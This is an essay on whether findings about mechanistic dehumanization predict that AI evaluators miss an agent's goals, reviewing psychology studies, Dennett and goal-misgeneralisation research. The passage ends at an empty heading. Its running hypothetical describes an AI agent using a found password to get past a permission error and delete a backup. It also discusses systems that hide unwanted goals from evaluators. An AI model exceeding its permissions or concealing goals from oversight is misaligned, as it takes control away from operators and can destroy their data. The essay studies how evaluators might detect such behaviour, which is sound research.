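# Whether dehumanization findings predict under-attribution of goals to AI systems

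## The findings on people and the prediction drawn from them

Researchers in social psychology have found that people attribute less of a mind to someone when they liken that person to a machine or treat them as an instrument. The prediction drawn from these findings is that people judging what an AI system is doing will overlook some of its goals if someone has described the system to them as a machine. But the findings are about people, and much would have to be true for them to apply to AI systems.

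Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a language model that can run commands as well as write text, tidy up its servers. The agent tries to delete a backup, gets a permission error, finds a password in an old file, and uses it to delete the backup. Two evaluators, who judge what AI systems do and why, read the log. One has been told in a briefing that the system is "a program that outputs likely next steps", and the other that it is "an agent pursuing an objective". The first briefing uses a *machine framing*, which describes a target by its mechanism, parts or programming. The second uses an *intentional framing*, which describes the same target by what it wants, believes or tries to do. If the prediction is right, evaluators given the machine framing will more often attribute the use of the password to a quirk of the training text, and approve a system that really is working to get rid of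 backups, than evaluators given the intentional framing.

### Seeing people as less than human

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) sorts accounts of dehumanization into two families. On the harms-based approach, dehumanizing people means treating them in a way that damages their humanity, while on the psychological approach it means thinking of them as less than human. Only the psychological approach can support a prediction about what evaluators notice, because someone who treats people terribly may still understand perfectly well what those people want.

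*A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) describes dehumanization, or thinking of someone as less than human, as a matter of degree, usually relative to another person or group. It need not be literal, and it can occur without dislike. The most common measures assess how far a target has some set of human characteristics. So a "dehumanized" person in such a study has typically scored lower than someone else, which is very different from being seen as having no mind.

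The relevant model of dehumanization comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who argued in *Dehumanization* (2006) that "human" has two meanings in everyday thought. Refinement, civility, moral sensibility and higher cognition seem uniquely human because animals lack them. Other traits, such as emotion, warmth, curiosity and individual agency, seem to belong to human nature whether or not animals share them. When participants in three studies rated personality traits on both meanings, the two ratings were either uncorrelated or negatively correlated.

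There are therefore two ways to deny somebody's humanity. Denying people the uniquely human traits makes them seem like animals, coarse and driven by appetite. Haslam called this *animalistic dehumanization*. Denying them human nature makes them seem like objects or automatons that are cold, rigid, passive and interchangeable. Haslam called this *mechanistic dehumanization* and associated it with medicine and technology more than with ethnic hatred, and with indifference more than disgust.

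Haslam's account includes a claim very close to the prediction about AI. He proposed that people who dehumanize someone mechanistically tend to explain that person's behavior by causes rather than intentions, while people who dehumanize someone animalistically tend to explain it by desires. As indirect support for the mechanistic claim, he drew on the psychologist Bertram Malle's finding that people cite reasons less, and background causes more, when they explain other people's behavior than when they explain their own. Haslam took this to imply a more mechanical view of others. But Malle compared self with others, so his result doesn't show how people explain the behavior of someone they liken to a machine.

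Haslam's other evidence is mixed. Participants rated "ambitious" and "determined" high on human nature, so a person who seems to lack human nature should also seem to want less. But Loughnan and Haslam found, using a test of implicit associations, that people link businesspeople with automata, even though few people doubt that businesspeople have goals. The researchers had in mind a stereotype of businesspeople as rational, self-controlled, unemotional and hardhearted.

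*Objectification* is seeing or treating a person as a thing, often as a tool for someone's purposes. It overlaps with mechanistic dehumanization, though theorists dispute by how much. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum divided it into seven parts: instrumentality, ownership, denial of autonomy, inertness, fungibility (treating people as interchangeable), violability and denial of subjectivity. Inertness and denial of autonomy bear on goals because they amount to seeing someone as lacking agency or self-determination. Instrumentality need not involve overlooking a person's goals. A boss can use a worker as a tool while knowing exactly what the worker wants, and that knowledge probably helps the boss do it. The philosopher Mari Mikkola goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In her central cases of misogyny, perpetrators treat women as subjects and aim to frustrate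 the goals those women have set for themselves, which is hard to do without recognizing those goals.

### Agency and experience

Psychologists usually measure the loss in terms of *mind attribution*, which means crediting a target with mental capacities, and they usually sort the ratings along two dimensions. These dimensions come from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), a survey based on 2,399 online questionnaires. In each questionnaire, people compared 13 characters two at a time on a single question, such as which was more able to feel pain. The characters included a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet.

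The researchers then used factor analysis, a method for finding groups of ratings that rise and fall together, and found two groups among the survey's 18 mental capacities. *Experience*, the perceived capacity to feel, consisted of hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven others. *Agency*, the perceived capacity to think, plan and act on intentions, consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience.

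Goals fall under agency, though the fit is imperfect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes agency as the capacities that people associate with goal setting and planning, and *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair* (2023) also lists goal-directed behavior under agency. However, the original survey had no item about goals, and the closest item, desire, fell under experience.

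Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, suspected that the two dimensions capture how people compare characters rather than how they divide up mental life, because each original participant had considered only one capacity. They instead had participants rate a character, such as a beetle or a robot, on 40 capacities. In all four studies the ratings fell into three clusters, which the researchers named body, heart and mind. "Working toward a goal" fell in the mind cluster, with remembering and seeing. "Having desires" fell in the body cluster, with hunger and pain. "Having intentions" was related to all three. Psychologists have not settled even the number of dimensions, and *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception* (2022) argues for only one.

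An evaluator might use "the system wants X", "it intends X" and "it is working toward X" as synonyms, but people think of desire, intention and goal pursuit as different parts of a mind. This makes the human findings awkward to cite, because a drop in perceived desire does not establish a drop in perceived goal pursuit, and goal pursuit is what an evaluator needs to detect.

### The physical, design and intentional stances

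The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes a way to talk about goals that does not depend on ratings of mind. It sets out three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. From the *physical stance*, one works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, one ignores the physics and assumes that the machine will do what its designers built it to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. From the *intentional stance*, one ascribes beliefs and desires to the machine (here, information about the board and the goal of winning) and works out the rational move. Even in 1971, only the intentional stance was practical against the best chess computers, because their own designers could no longer predict their moves from the program.

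"A program that outputs likely next steps" is a design-stance description, which may or may not stop an evaluator from taking the intentional stance as well. Dennett thought people could switch stances at will. A person could take the intentional stance as a chess computer's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. He added that anyone is free to refuse the intentional stance toward the computer "and accept its checkmates".

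Refusing to take the intentional stance can hide something real. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) imagined Martians who predict human affairs from physics alone, down to the finger movements of a stockbroker phoning in an order for 500 shares. They predict every movement correctly but miss that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order. Dennett held that this pattern is objective. The example gives the prediction strong philosophical support, because an observer with a complete mechanical description overlooks the goal. But the Martians never take the intentional stance toward human beings, and an evaluator who has read one sentence about outputs is in a very different position.

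Dennett also described the opposite mistake. Someone could suppose that a lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there, and the lectern's behavior would always fit that supposition. But the supposition is worthless because it predicts nothing about lecterns that people did not already know.

People also take the intentional stance toward things they know have no mind. Theriault and Young (2014) give the example of a clock or a car with "its own agenda". An evaluator can therefore rate an AI system very low on mind and still predict its behavior by attributing goals to it. An experiment that records only the ratings would show a drop even if the evaluator's way of predicting the system had not changed.

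### Goals that nobody intended

*Goal-directedness* is the degree to which a system's behavior is organized to bring about some outcome and adjusts when circumstances change. This definition does not require feelings or consciousness. The agent in the log adjusted in this way when it encountered a permission error and found another way to carry out the same deletion.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) quantifies the idea as, roughly, how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it is directed at a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random. Suppose a mouse at a single fork always goes left, where the cheese is. The cheese hypothesis gives that choice a probability of 1, while a random guess gives it ½, so the gain is log₂(1) − log₂(½) = 1 bit. If the mouse turns at random, the gain is zero. Oddly, a mouse that always turns away from the cheese also scores one bit,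 because its behavior also depends on where the cheese is.

Such measures trace directly back to Dennett. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes earlier work in which Orseau and colleagues, starting from the intentional stance, computed the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". They tested the method only in small grid worlds. The two evaluators face much the same choice, except that someone has inclined them toward one answer before they see the data. The data do not always settle the question. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that a system with goals its developers would not want may behave well whenever good behavior serves those goals.

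A system can come to have such goals because developers train it toward behavior that scores well and cannot fully predict what it will learn in the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In goal misspecification, the goal that people give the system only imperfectly matches the one they intend. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones. In goal misgeneralisation, the system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. For example, one game-playing agent kept heading for a coin's old position after researchers had moved the coin.

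Misgeneralisation is possible because two goals can produce identical behavior throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. Two goals can fit its training equally well but lead to different behavior on adversarial code, and the agent may learn either one. Under the paper's definition, an agent that misgeneralises remains capable while it pursues the wrong goal, which makes such cases easy to misread. Dennett observed that people generally reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, and someone who thinks of a system as a machine may assume it is broken when it is competently doing the wrong thing.

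To judge that a system lacks a goal it has is a *miss*. To judge that it has a goal it lacks is a *false alarm*. Scoring either one requires knowing the answer, and researchers can arrange to know it with a *planted goal*, an objective that they deliberately train into a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that evaluators read logs from 100 systems, half of which have a planted goal:

| Framing | Misses (of 50) | False alarms (of 50) | Total errors |
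|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The machine framing has doubled the misses here and halved the false alarms, so the evaluators are wrong as often as they would be without it. An average rating of how goal-driven the systems seem would also have fallen, but it would not have shown which kind of error had changed. For this prediction, *under-attribution* means a rate of misses higher than the available evidence warrants. Some misses are warranted, such as when the log contains no trace of the goal.

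### The inference in five premises

The argument from people to AI systems needs all of the following:

1. Likening people to machines lowers the mind that others attribute to them.
2. The drop includes goals, as well as feelings and warmth.
3. The same process operates when the target is an AI system.
4. The drop produces misses: evaluators overlook goals that are there.
5. It affects trained evaluators, who have logs to read and a professional reason to look.

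If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 33%. These figures are only illustrative, but an argument can be unlikely to hold even when each of its premises is fairly likely.

Each premise could be false independently. The apparent reduction in the mind attributed to dehumanized people may be partly an artifact of measurement. Enock and colleagues, whose critique the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, argue that some standard measures confuse dehumanization with the attribution of antisocial traits. Vaes has replied to them. Or the reduction may be real but not extend to goals. The stereotype of the businessperson suggests that observers can see someone as lacking warmth but still ambitious.

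Extending the findings from people to AI relies on a theory that dehumanization is the reverse of anthropomorphism, the crediting of nonhuman things with human qualities. The prediction could fail because nobody starts out seeing a server-cleaning agent as fully human. Evaluators who give an agent lower ratings for intentions also may not miss its goals. An evaluator can rate the agent two out of seven for "has intentions" and still report that it was targeting the backups.

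The prediction might also fail for experts, if training teaches them to think of a system as both mechanical and pursuing a goal. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that gathered the judgments of 272 specialists, thought this way about systems that critics view as a "stochastic parrot", a mere simulator of language. The participant wrote that such a system could still take harmful actions outside human intention, and "I choose to treat this as 'pursuing a goal'". One comment is weak evidence about evaluators in general, but it shows that a person can hold both views.

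If a premise is false, the inference fails, but the prediction could still be true. An evaluator who believes that the system is "a program that outputs likely next steps" has some reason to expect it to have fewer goals, and might miss the agent's interest in backups for that reason alone. An experiment could therefore find more misses under a machine framing, as predicted, without showing that anything like dehumanization caused them.

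## Reading the studies on people: does seeing a person as a machine hide that person's goals?

The first two premises are that likening people to machines lowers the mind others attribute to them, and that this drop includes their goals. Research on factory workers provides the closest human parallel to a machine framing, since few people are easier to describe mechanically than someone who repeats one movement in time with a machine. Studies of sexual objectification, such as those by Loughnan and colleagues (2010) and Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011), are less relevant because they examine the effects of focusing on a person's body rather than describing the person as a mechanism.

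### Factory workers and artisans

Andrighetto, Baldissarri and Volpato (2017), in *(Still) Modern Times*, ran three studies on whether factory work leads observers to objectify the people who do it. In the first, they varied how repetitive the worker's movements were, how fragmented the job was, and how much it depended on a machine. Each feature made participants see the worker as more like an instrument and less able to experience human mental states. In the other two studies, participants watched a video of a factory worker or an artisan and focused on either the manual activity or the person. Focusing on the activity made participants see the factory worker, but not the artisan, as more like an instrument and less able to experience mental states.

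The focus studies resemble a machine framing quite closely, because viewers saw the same worker do the same thing and only the viewers' instructions differed. The result for the artisan suggests that focusing on an activity reduces perceived mind only if the activity looks mechanical. But "mental states" covers both thinking and feeling, so we can't tell from these results whether viewers attributed fewer goals to the worker.

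*Workers as Objects* (Baldissarri, Valtorta and colleagues, 2017) measured agency and experience separately. Sixty-eight undergraduates, 54 of them women, each watched two videos of just under two minutes. In one, a factory worker repeatedly inserted a unit into a welding machine, in time with the machine. In the other, an artisan made a whole chair, starting with cutting the wood. The students then rated each worker's mental abilities from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven items measured agency, including self-control, planning and thought. Eleven measured experience, including fear, personality and consciousness.

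| Average rating | Factory worker | Artisan | Difference | Partial η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 4.67 | 5.18 | 0.51 | .21 |
| Experience | 4.73 | 5.20 | 0.47 | .25 |

Partial η² is the share of the variation in ratings that the type of work accounts for, after removing stable differences between raters. By the usual conventions, .21 and .25 are large. But when everyone rates both workers, the value can be large even if most students rated the factory worker only a little lower. The gap here was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the factory worker's agency rating was still above the midpoint of 4. The study is good evidence for a modest version of the first premise. It is also some evidence for the second, because agency ratings fell about as much as experience ratings did.

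Students may have rated the artisan higher for planning because the artisan in the video really was planning more. Making a chair involves deciding what to do next, and feeding a welding machine mostly doesn't. Vaes and colleagues, in their process account of dehumanization, acknowledge that ratings of human traits become hard to interpret when something else about the target could explain a low score. For example, they say people would attribute fewer such traits to children than to adults. Baldissarri and colleagues also warn that their videos contained many possible confounding variables. The focus studies avoid this problem because they compare reactions to a single video, but they don't report agency separately.

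The correlations pose a more interesting difficulty. For each student, the researchers calculated the difference between the ratings of the two workers on each measure. If seeing work as mechanical lowers the worker's perceived agency, students who saw a larger difference in how repetitive, fragmented and machine-dependent the jobs were should also have seen a larger difference in agency. But the two differences were almost uncorrelated (r = −.03). The difference in agency did correlate with how alienating (estranging or mortifying) the students thought the factory job was (r = −.42).

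Baldissarri and colleagues propose that mechanical work seems alienating and that this alienation lowers perceived agency. They estimated this indirect effect at −.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −.26 to −.04. They may be right, but the students gave all these ratings in the same session, so the correlations can't establish which judgment came first. If they are right, the drop in perceived agency depends on what people think a job does to a human being, and describing a mechanism might not be enough to cause it.

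The students also took an Implicit Association Test, which uses sorting speed to estimate how strongly people associate words with pictures. They were faster when pictures of the factory worker shared a key with words such as "tool" and "machine" than with words such as "person". However, students with a stronger association did not reliably see a larger gap in agency (r = −.11) or in experience (r = −.01). With 68 people, a correlation must be at least about .24 in either direction to reach significance, so the study could easily have missed a weak link.

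This kind of association is also weak evidence that anyone sees a worker as a thing. In *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis* (2021), the psychologist Harriet Over points out that a rat can learn to associate a grey square with food without thinking that the square is food. The factory video showed someone working at a machine, and "machine" was one of the words, so viewers could have associated the worker with that word without seeing the worker as a machine.

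### People who do harm

Research on people who hurt others finds much larger drops in perceived agency. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* (Khamitov, Rotman and Piazza, 2016) reports six studies, with 542 participants in total, that tested moral typecasting theory, which holds that people see anyone who does great good or great harm as highly agentic. In the first study, participants read about a man who spent his nights mugging people, a man who spent his nights giving people food and shelter, or a man who worked in retail. On a seven-point scale, average agency ratings were 3.35 for the mugger, 5.95 for the benefactor and 5.06 for the retail worker. The pattern extended to companies. A cigarette maker whose products caused more disease than normal scored 4.03, against 4.79 for one whose products caused less.

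The average ratings don't show whether harmful people seem less goal-oriented, or by how much. One of the seven items asked whether the person appeared capable of "making plans and working toward goal", but the researchers report only the average of all seven. Three of the others concerned telling right from wrong, understanding how other people feel and exercising self-restraint, and a mugger will obviously get low ratings on those. If participants had given the mugger the same scores as the retail worker on the remaining four items, the mugger's average of 3.35 would require scores of about 1.1 on these three, almost the lowest possible. That is unlikely, so the mugger probably also scored lower on some of the more purely cognitive abilities, though planning may not be one of them.

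In the fourth study, a factor analysis by Khamitov and colleagues grouped the three moral items with most of the items on denial of humanness, while planning, thinking and remembering formed a separate group. This suggests that people can think badly of someone's morals and self-control while judging their planning separately. The fifth study did not clearly replicate this split, since nearly all the agency items stayed together.

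The fourth study also included a fraudster who had persuaded six clients to give him money to invest, moved almost $127,000 of it into his own accounts and spent it on himself. Participants rated his agency at 4.14, compared with 5.86 for a schoolteacher. They rated his mental abilities low even though everyone who read the description knew what his goal was.

Khamitov and colleagues make the same distinction in arguing against moral typecasting theory. Its proponents, Gray and Wegner, had mostly measured agency by asking how intentional an act was and how much blame or praise the person deserved. Khamitov and colleagues object that seeing an act as intentional only requires seeing it as directed at a goal, not crediting the person with much rationality, imagination or self-control. They allow that the theory may still hold if "agency" means only intention and blame. The two groups therefore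 reached opposite conclusions about harmful people partly because Gray and Wegner asked about the person's acts, while Khamitov and colleagues asked about the person's abilities.

One study also included a second measure of agency, based on traits such as "tenacious", "willful" and "energetic", which seem closer to pursuing a goal than memory or empathy do. After adjusting for how much participants liked each man, a man who tortured stray animals scored lower on these traits than one who delivered meals to the needy. The difference between the torturer and a man who played the guitar was only marginally significant (p = .097). This is perhaps the best evidence in the six studies that perceived goal pursuit itself can fall, though the comparison with an ordinary person, the guitar player, is weak.

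In the last study, participants imagined that John had mugged either their own mother or a gang member. Those who imagined their mother as the victim denied him more humanness (6.15 against 5.69 on a seven-point scale). One of the eight items in that measure was whether he seemed "mechanical and cold, like a robot". But the two groups rated his agency about the same (p = .71), so a person can evidently seem less human without seeming less able to think and plan.

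### Using people and punishing them

The original claim was about treating people as instruments as well as likening them to machines. Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested something close to this claim in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*. They argue that seeing less of a mind in victims makes people more willing to harm them for gain, but no more willing to harm them as punishment. Their measures covered agency (having intentions and making plans), experience (feeling pain and suffering), the capacity for love and compassion, and the capacity for anger and hatred.

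In the fourth experiment, which had 352 participants, some people imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10, while others only imagined the stranger. Those who imagined the pinprick rated the stranger as having less of a mind (3.91 against 4.46 on a five-point scale). Other participants imagined a stranger who was evil and enjoyed making people suffer. Those who imagined pricking him as a punishment gave, if anything, slightly higher ratings than those who didn't (3.98 against 3.78, p = .082). When the evil stranger was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind to begin with, imagining the punishment raised his ratings from 2.98 to 3.60.

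Whether people attribute more or less mind to someone depends partly on what they want from that person. People who want to use someone seem to benefit from seeing the victim as having little inner life, while people who want to punish someone need to see the victim as capable of deserving it. An observer who holds a target responsible might therefore see more intention, so hostile or detached attitudes may not always lower perceived mind. FORRT, a project that records replications, lists one replication of this research, by Holzmeister and colleagues in 2024, as successful.

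The experiments give less clear evidence about goals. The ratings in the pinprick experiment are averaged over all the capacities, so the drop might have been mostly in feelings. The first experiment has a separate result for agency. The fewer intentions and plans participants attributed to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals, the more they approved of using them (r = −.41). But this is a correlation, and it pools people and animals, whose ability to plan differs greatly.

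The second experiment suggests that dehumanization can be quite selective. Participants rated ISIS terrorists as less human overall than Iraqi civilians (4.45 against 4.83). Rai and colleagues trace the difference to love and compassion, on which the terrorists scored 3.65 and the civilians 4.78. There is no sign that participants thought the terrorists had trouble forming intentions. The researchers acknowledge that people who commit violence may engage in "selective dehumanization", denying victims some human attributes while upholding others. Over and other critics of the idea that dehumanization drives mass violence argue that people often attack a group because they believe it has malevolent intentions.

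### Agency in Nazi propaganda

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, looked for both patterns in Nazi propaganda about Jews. They extracted the passages that referred to Jews from 140 pieces in an archive of English translations, and counted mental-state words using a dictionary of 326 terms. The dictionary classes words such as "plan" and "think" as agency, and words such as "hurt" and "enjoy" as experience. The passages totaled 57,011 words and came from 58 months between November 1927 and April 1945. As a control, the researchers also collected passages from the same propaganda that did not refer to Jews.

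They date the start of the Holocaust to July 1941 and fitted this model to each series:

y = b₀ + b₁(months since November 1927) + b₂(1 from July 1941, otherwise 0) + b₃(months since July 1941) + error

Here y is the share of mental-state words in a month's text. The coefficient b₁ is the monthly trend before July 1941, b₂ is the jump at that date, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

| | Agency, text about Jews | Experience, text about Jews | Agency, control text | Experience, control text |
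|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier trend (b₁) | −0.002 (p = .23) | −0.004 (p = .032) | 0.01 (p < .001) | 0.01 (p < .001) |
| Jump (b₂) | 0.47 (p = .04) | 0.32 (p = .22) | 0.45 (p = .036) | −0.20 (p = .40) |
| Change in trend (b₃) | 0.01 (p = .064) | 0.009 (p = .24) | −0.02 (p = .008) | −0.02 (p = .03) |

Before July 1941, experience terms became rarer in the passages about Jews, while agency terms showed no significant trend. Afterward, agency terms became more common. The words that increased included "plans" and "goal", along with "evil" and "infernal". Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists were demonizing Jews, portraying them as skilled at planning but subhuman in their morals.

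If that is right, it is an important counterexample to the second premise. The propagandists invented a Jewish conspiracy, so one of the worst cases of dehumanization in history involved false alarms about goals rather than overlooked goals. However, the propaganda depicted Jews as disease and vermin, not as machines, so the case is better evidence about dehumanization in general than about the mechanistic kind.

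The statistics are also less decisive than this account suggests. The two earlier trends, −0.002 and −0.004, differ by no more than the standard error of either one, so the data don't show that experience fell faster than agency. The jump in agency terms was almost as large in the control text, which suggests that the propaganda as a whole had changed. In the years before July 1941, agency terms were becoming more common in the control text but not in the passages about Jews. Agency terms in those passages were therefore also declining relative to the surrounding text, which is closer to what the second premise predicts.

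Missing data make these findings more uncertain. Of the 210 months in the period, 102 had no propaganda in the archive and another 50 had fewer than 100 usable words. The gaps affected 81% of the months before the Holocaust and 44% of those after it began. A single person selected the passages, so the researchers could not check how reliable the selection was. They call their results suggestive, which seems right. Still, the specific words that became more frequent are hard to reconcile with the idea that dehumanizing people always means seeing fewer goals in them.

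### The dispute between Over and her critics

Over uses cases like this one to argue more generally that although people may deny some mental states to members of other groups, they frequently attribute others. Nazi propaganda attacked Jews for supposed cunning and scheming. People who look down on drug addicts describe them as greedy, which is a claim about what they want. Over also thinks researchers have based their idea of humanness on a list of flattering traits. Haslam's participants compared humans with other species, and Over predicts that they would have mentioned greed, jealousy and spite if they had compared humans with angels instead. A group that scores low on the usual list may therefore score high on human traits missing from it.

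Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, reply that Over has attacked a straw man and ignored much of the evidence. They say that no psychological account treats dehumanization as a categorical denial of humanity. They also argue that rationality, civility and depth are human traits, whereas spite and disloyalty are ways of evaluating human beings. On this view, calling a group spiteful insults it without recognizing its humanity. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, judge that Over's challenges mostly target an exaggerated version of the research but raise some much-needed questions.

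In *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, her reply to these commentaries, Over doubts that many readers will see the distinction between a trait and an evaluation, and proposes a test. Researchers should ask about undesirable human traits as well as desirable ones. People who see a group as less human should credit it with less warmth and less spite, while people who merely dislike the group should credit it with less warmth but more spite. One later study, *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024), supports Over's view in the case of punishment, as its title indicates.

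Who is right about the word "human" matters less for the prediction about goals. Cunning and scheming both involve pursuing a goal, usually a hidden one, so someone who attributes them to a group is looking for its goals, whether or not they count as human traits. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam's point that dehumanization is a matter of degree also weakens the second premise. An observer who thinks a person is somewhat worse at planning than other people still thinks that person makes plans, and has good reason to notice them.

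Over's main examples are enemies and despised groups, whom people often fear and watch closely, but few people fear the worker at the welding machine. Haslam associated mechanistic dehumanization with indifference, and an indifferent observer might overlook goals where a hostile one would imagine them. Over's examples of demonization therefore show that dehumanization doesn't always hide goals, but mechanistic dehumanization still might.

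### Rating an ability and noticing a goal

Participants in almost all these studies rated how capable someone was of planning, thinking or having intentions. These ratings can't show whether people overlook goals, because there is no correct answer to compare them with when, for example, someone gives a factory worker 4 out of 7 for planning. To test whether people overlook goals, researchers would have to show them someone pursuing a particular goal, ask what that person is trying to do, and count how often they miss it.

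How good people think someone is at planning doesn't determine whether they recognize that person's goals. A parent may think a toddler is terrible at planning and still know exactly why the toddler is dragging a chair towards the biscuit tin. Someone may also regard a colleague as a brilliant strategist and have no idea that the colleague is about to resign. A low opinion of someone's ability might make people less likely to look for a goal, but that claim needs its own evidence.

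None of the studies described so far shows whether seeing a person as a machine hides that person's goals. The factory-worker studies measured how instrument-like the worker seemed, what mental abilities participants attributed to the worker, and which words they associated with the worker, but not what they thought the worker was trying to do. Khamitov and colleagues generally described the harmful person's activities to participants, which left them little to discover. Rai and colleagues asked about capacities and willingness to harm. Landry and colleagues counted words that propagandists had chosen to persuade people, which is poor evidence of what anyone noticed.

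Two other findings that Over describes in her review come somewhat closer to testing this. Harris and Fiske found that adults used fewer mental-state words when describing the daily activities of homeless people and drug addicts. This measures what people think to mention without prompting, which an evaluator's report also depends on. But participants may have noticed wishes that they didn't mention, and the study gave them no particular goal to find.

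Hackel, Looser and van Bavel found that people have stricter criteria for seeing a mind behind an artificial face when the face belongs to another group. This is a judgment about whether a mind is present, rather than how much of one there is. If people became stricter about goals in the same way, they would miss more real goals and imagine fewer false ones. But the participants were judging whether a face had a mind, which is very different from working out what a person wants.

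Researchers could run a simple, direct test on people by filming the worker at the welding machine twice, once working normally and once quietly jamming the machine every few minutes to slow the line. Viewers would focus on either the activity or the person, as in the studies by Andrighetto and colleagues, and then say what they thought the worker was trying to do. If the second premise is right, those who focused on the activity would miss the sabotage more often. But they would also be watching the worker's hands, so the instruction that lowers their opinion of the worker's mind might help them catch the sabotage.

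## Checking whether the findings carry over from people to AI

The third premise is that the same process operates when the target is an AI system. Experiments that use only people as targets cannot establish this, and there are reasons both to expect and to doubt that the effect carries over.

### Anthropomorphism in reverse

The best case for transfer is a theory that covers both people and machines. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that three factors largely determine how much people anthropomorphize something. *Elicited agent knowledge* is what people know about human beings, which comes to mind easily when they try to make sense of something unfamiliar. *Effectance motivation* is the wish to understand and predict what is happening. *Sociality motivation* is the wish for company. On this theory, a lonely person should strongly anthropomorphize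 a laptop that talks and keeps freezing for no obvious reason.

*Social Cognition Unbound* (2010) says these factors also help explain dehumanization, which it calls the inverse of anthropomorphism. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) defines dehumanization the same way. On this view, a machine framing works through elicited knowledge, a mechanism that doesn't require the target to be human. When someone calls a worker a cog, the listener thinks of what machines are like instead of what people are like, and an evaluator does the same when someone calls the server-cleaning agent a program.

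"Inverse" may be too strong a word, though. *Moved by Observing the Love of Others*, which concerns attitudes to other groups, suggests that humanization is not simply the opposite of dehumanization, and cites research on how politicians describe ethnic groups in Malaysian newspapers. This evidence is indirect, because seeing a person as more human is different from crediting a machine with human qualities, but it does mean that the symmetry needs its own evidence.

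The theory also gives a reason to expect a weaker effect in evaluators. According to *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* (2014), the wish to predict others' actions is a major reason why people attribute minds to them, and people monitor and anticipate their enemies in particular. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, 2010) identifies uncertainty about causes as one of the basic triggers of this wish. Unlike a student watching a video of a factory worker, an evaluator with a puzzling log needs to work out what the agent will do next, and so is in an almost ideal position to start attributing a mind to it.

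A machine framing could still have an effect if it left the evaluator feeling that there was nothing to explain. The description "a program that outputs likely next steps" might do that, because it fits any log, whether the agent finds a password and deletes the backup or gives up after the permission error. An evaluator who accepts it as an explanation stops being puzzled but can't predict the agent any better.

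### Knowing that someone has a mind

People know that other people have minds. A viewer may have a low opinion of a factory worker's planning, but won't doubt that the worker wants things. This knowledge probably limits how much mind people deny to one another, and may be one reason the factory-worker ratings dropped by only about half a point. People have no such knowledge about AI systems, so the effect could be larger for AI.

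Some invented numbers show when this argument works. Suppose that a machine framing leads observers to divide the odds that a target has a certain goal by three:

| Confidence in the goal before the framing | Confidence afterwards | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 2 points |
| 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 10% | 4% | 6 points |

The effect barely lowers the confidence of evaluators who are nearly certain of a goal, as they usually are with people. It lowers confidence much more in evaluators who are undecided, but those who already think the goal is unlikely have little confidence to lose. The effect is therefore larger with AI only if evaluators start somewhere in the middle. The log can make them nearly certain again, which returns them to the top of the table. If it shows the agent trying four different ways to delete the same backup, an evaluator may be as sure of that goal as of any person's.

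Uncertainty also makes people easier to push toward attributing goals. An intentional framing that tripled the odds would move an undecided evaluator from 50% to 75%. A large gap between the two framings could therefore come partly from evaluators seeing goals that aren't there because someone told them to expect an agent with an objective.

### A metaphor for people and a fact about AI

The most important difference between the two cases may be that "machine" is a metaphor, usually an unflattering one, when applied to a worker, but a literal description of an AI system. Someone who calls a worker a machine is commenting on the worker's standing, whereas an evaluator who hears a language model called a machine may learn nothing new. If so, the framing might have no effect.

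One reply is that a true description can still direct attention. An evaluator who has just read a description of a system in terms of outputs and probabilities may try to explain its behavior by a quirk of the training text before looking for a plan. The description might even have more influence because it is true, since a listener can dismiss "she's a robot" as an insult, but an evaluator has no grounds to dismiss "it's a program".

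The wording of the description will affect what evaluators expect of the agent. Phillips and de Visser list order, efficiency, rigidity and passivity among the traits that people consider typical of machines. A passive thing pursues nothing, so the association with passivity favors the prediction. However, they also list goal-directedness as a characteristic of robots. If the briefing described the agent as "a robot for deleting files", an evaluator might expect it to pursue deletion relentlessly, and might notice the goal sooner.

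Phillips and de Visser also suggest that learning how robots work may limit the human qualities people attribute to them. This is a proposal within a conceptual framework, not an experimental result. Their example is a robot with "eyes" that a knowledgeable observer recognizes as decoration meant to make people comfortable. An observer who stops believing that the robot sees through them has corrected a mistake. Thinking of an AI system as a machine may therefore make an observer's beliefs more accurate, whereas thinking of a person that way makes them less accurate.

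### How far the ratings can fall

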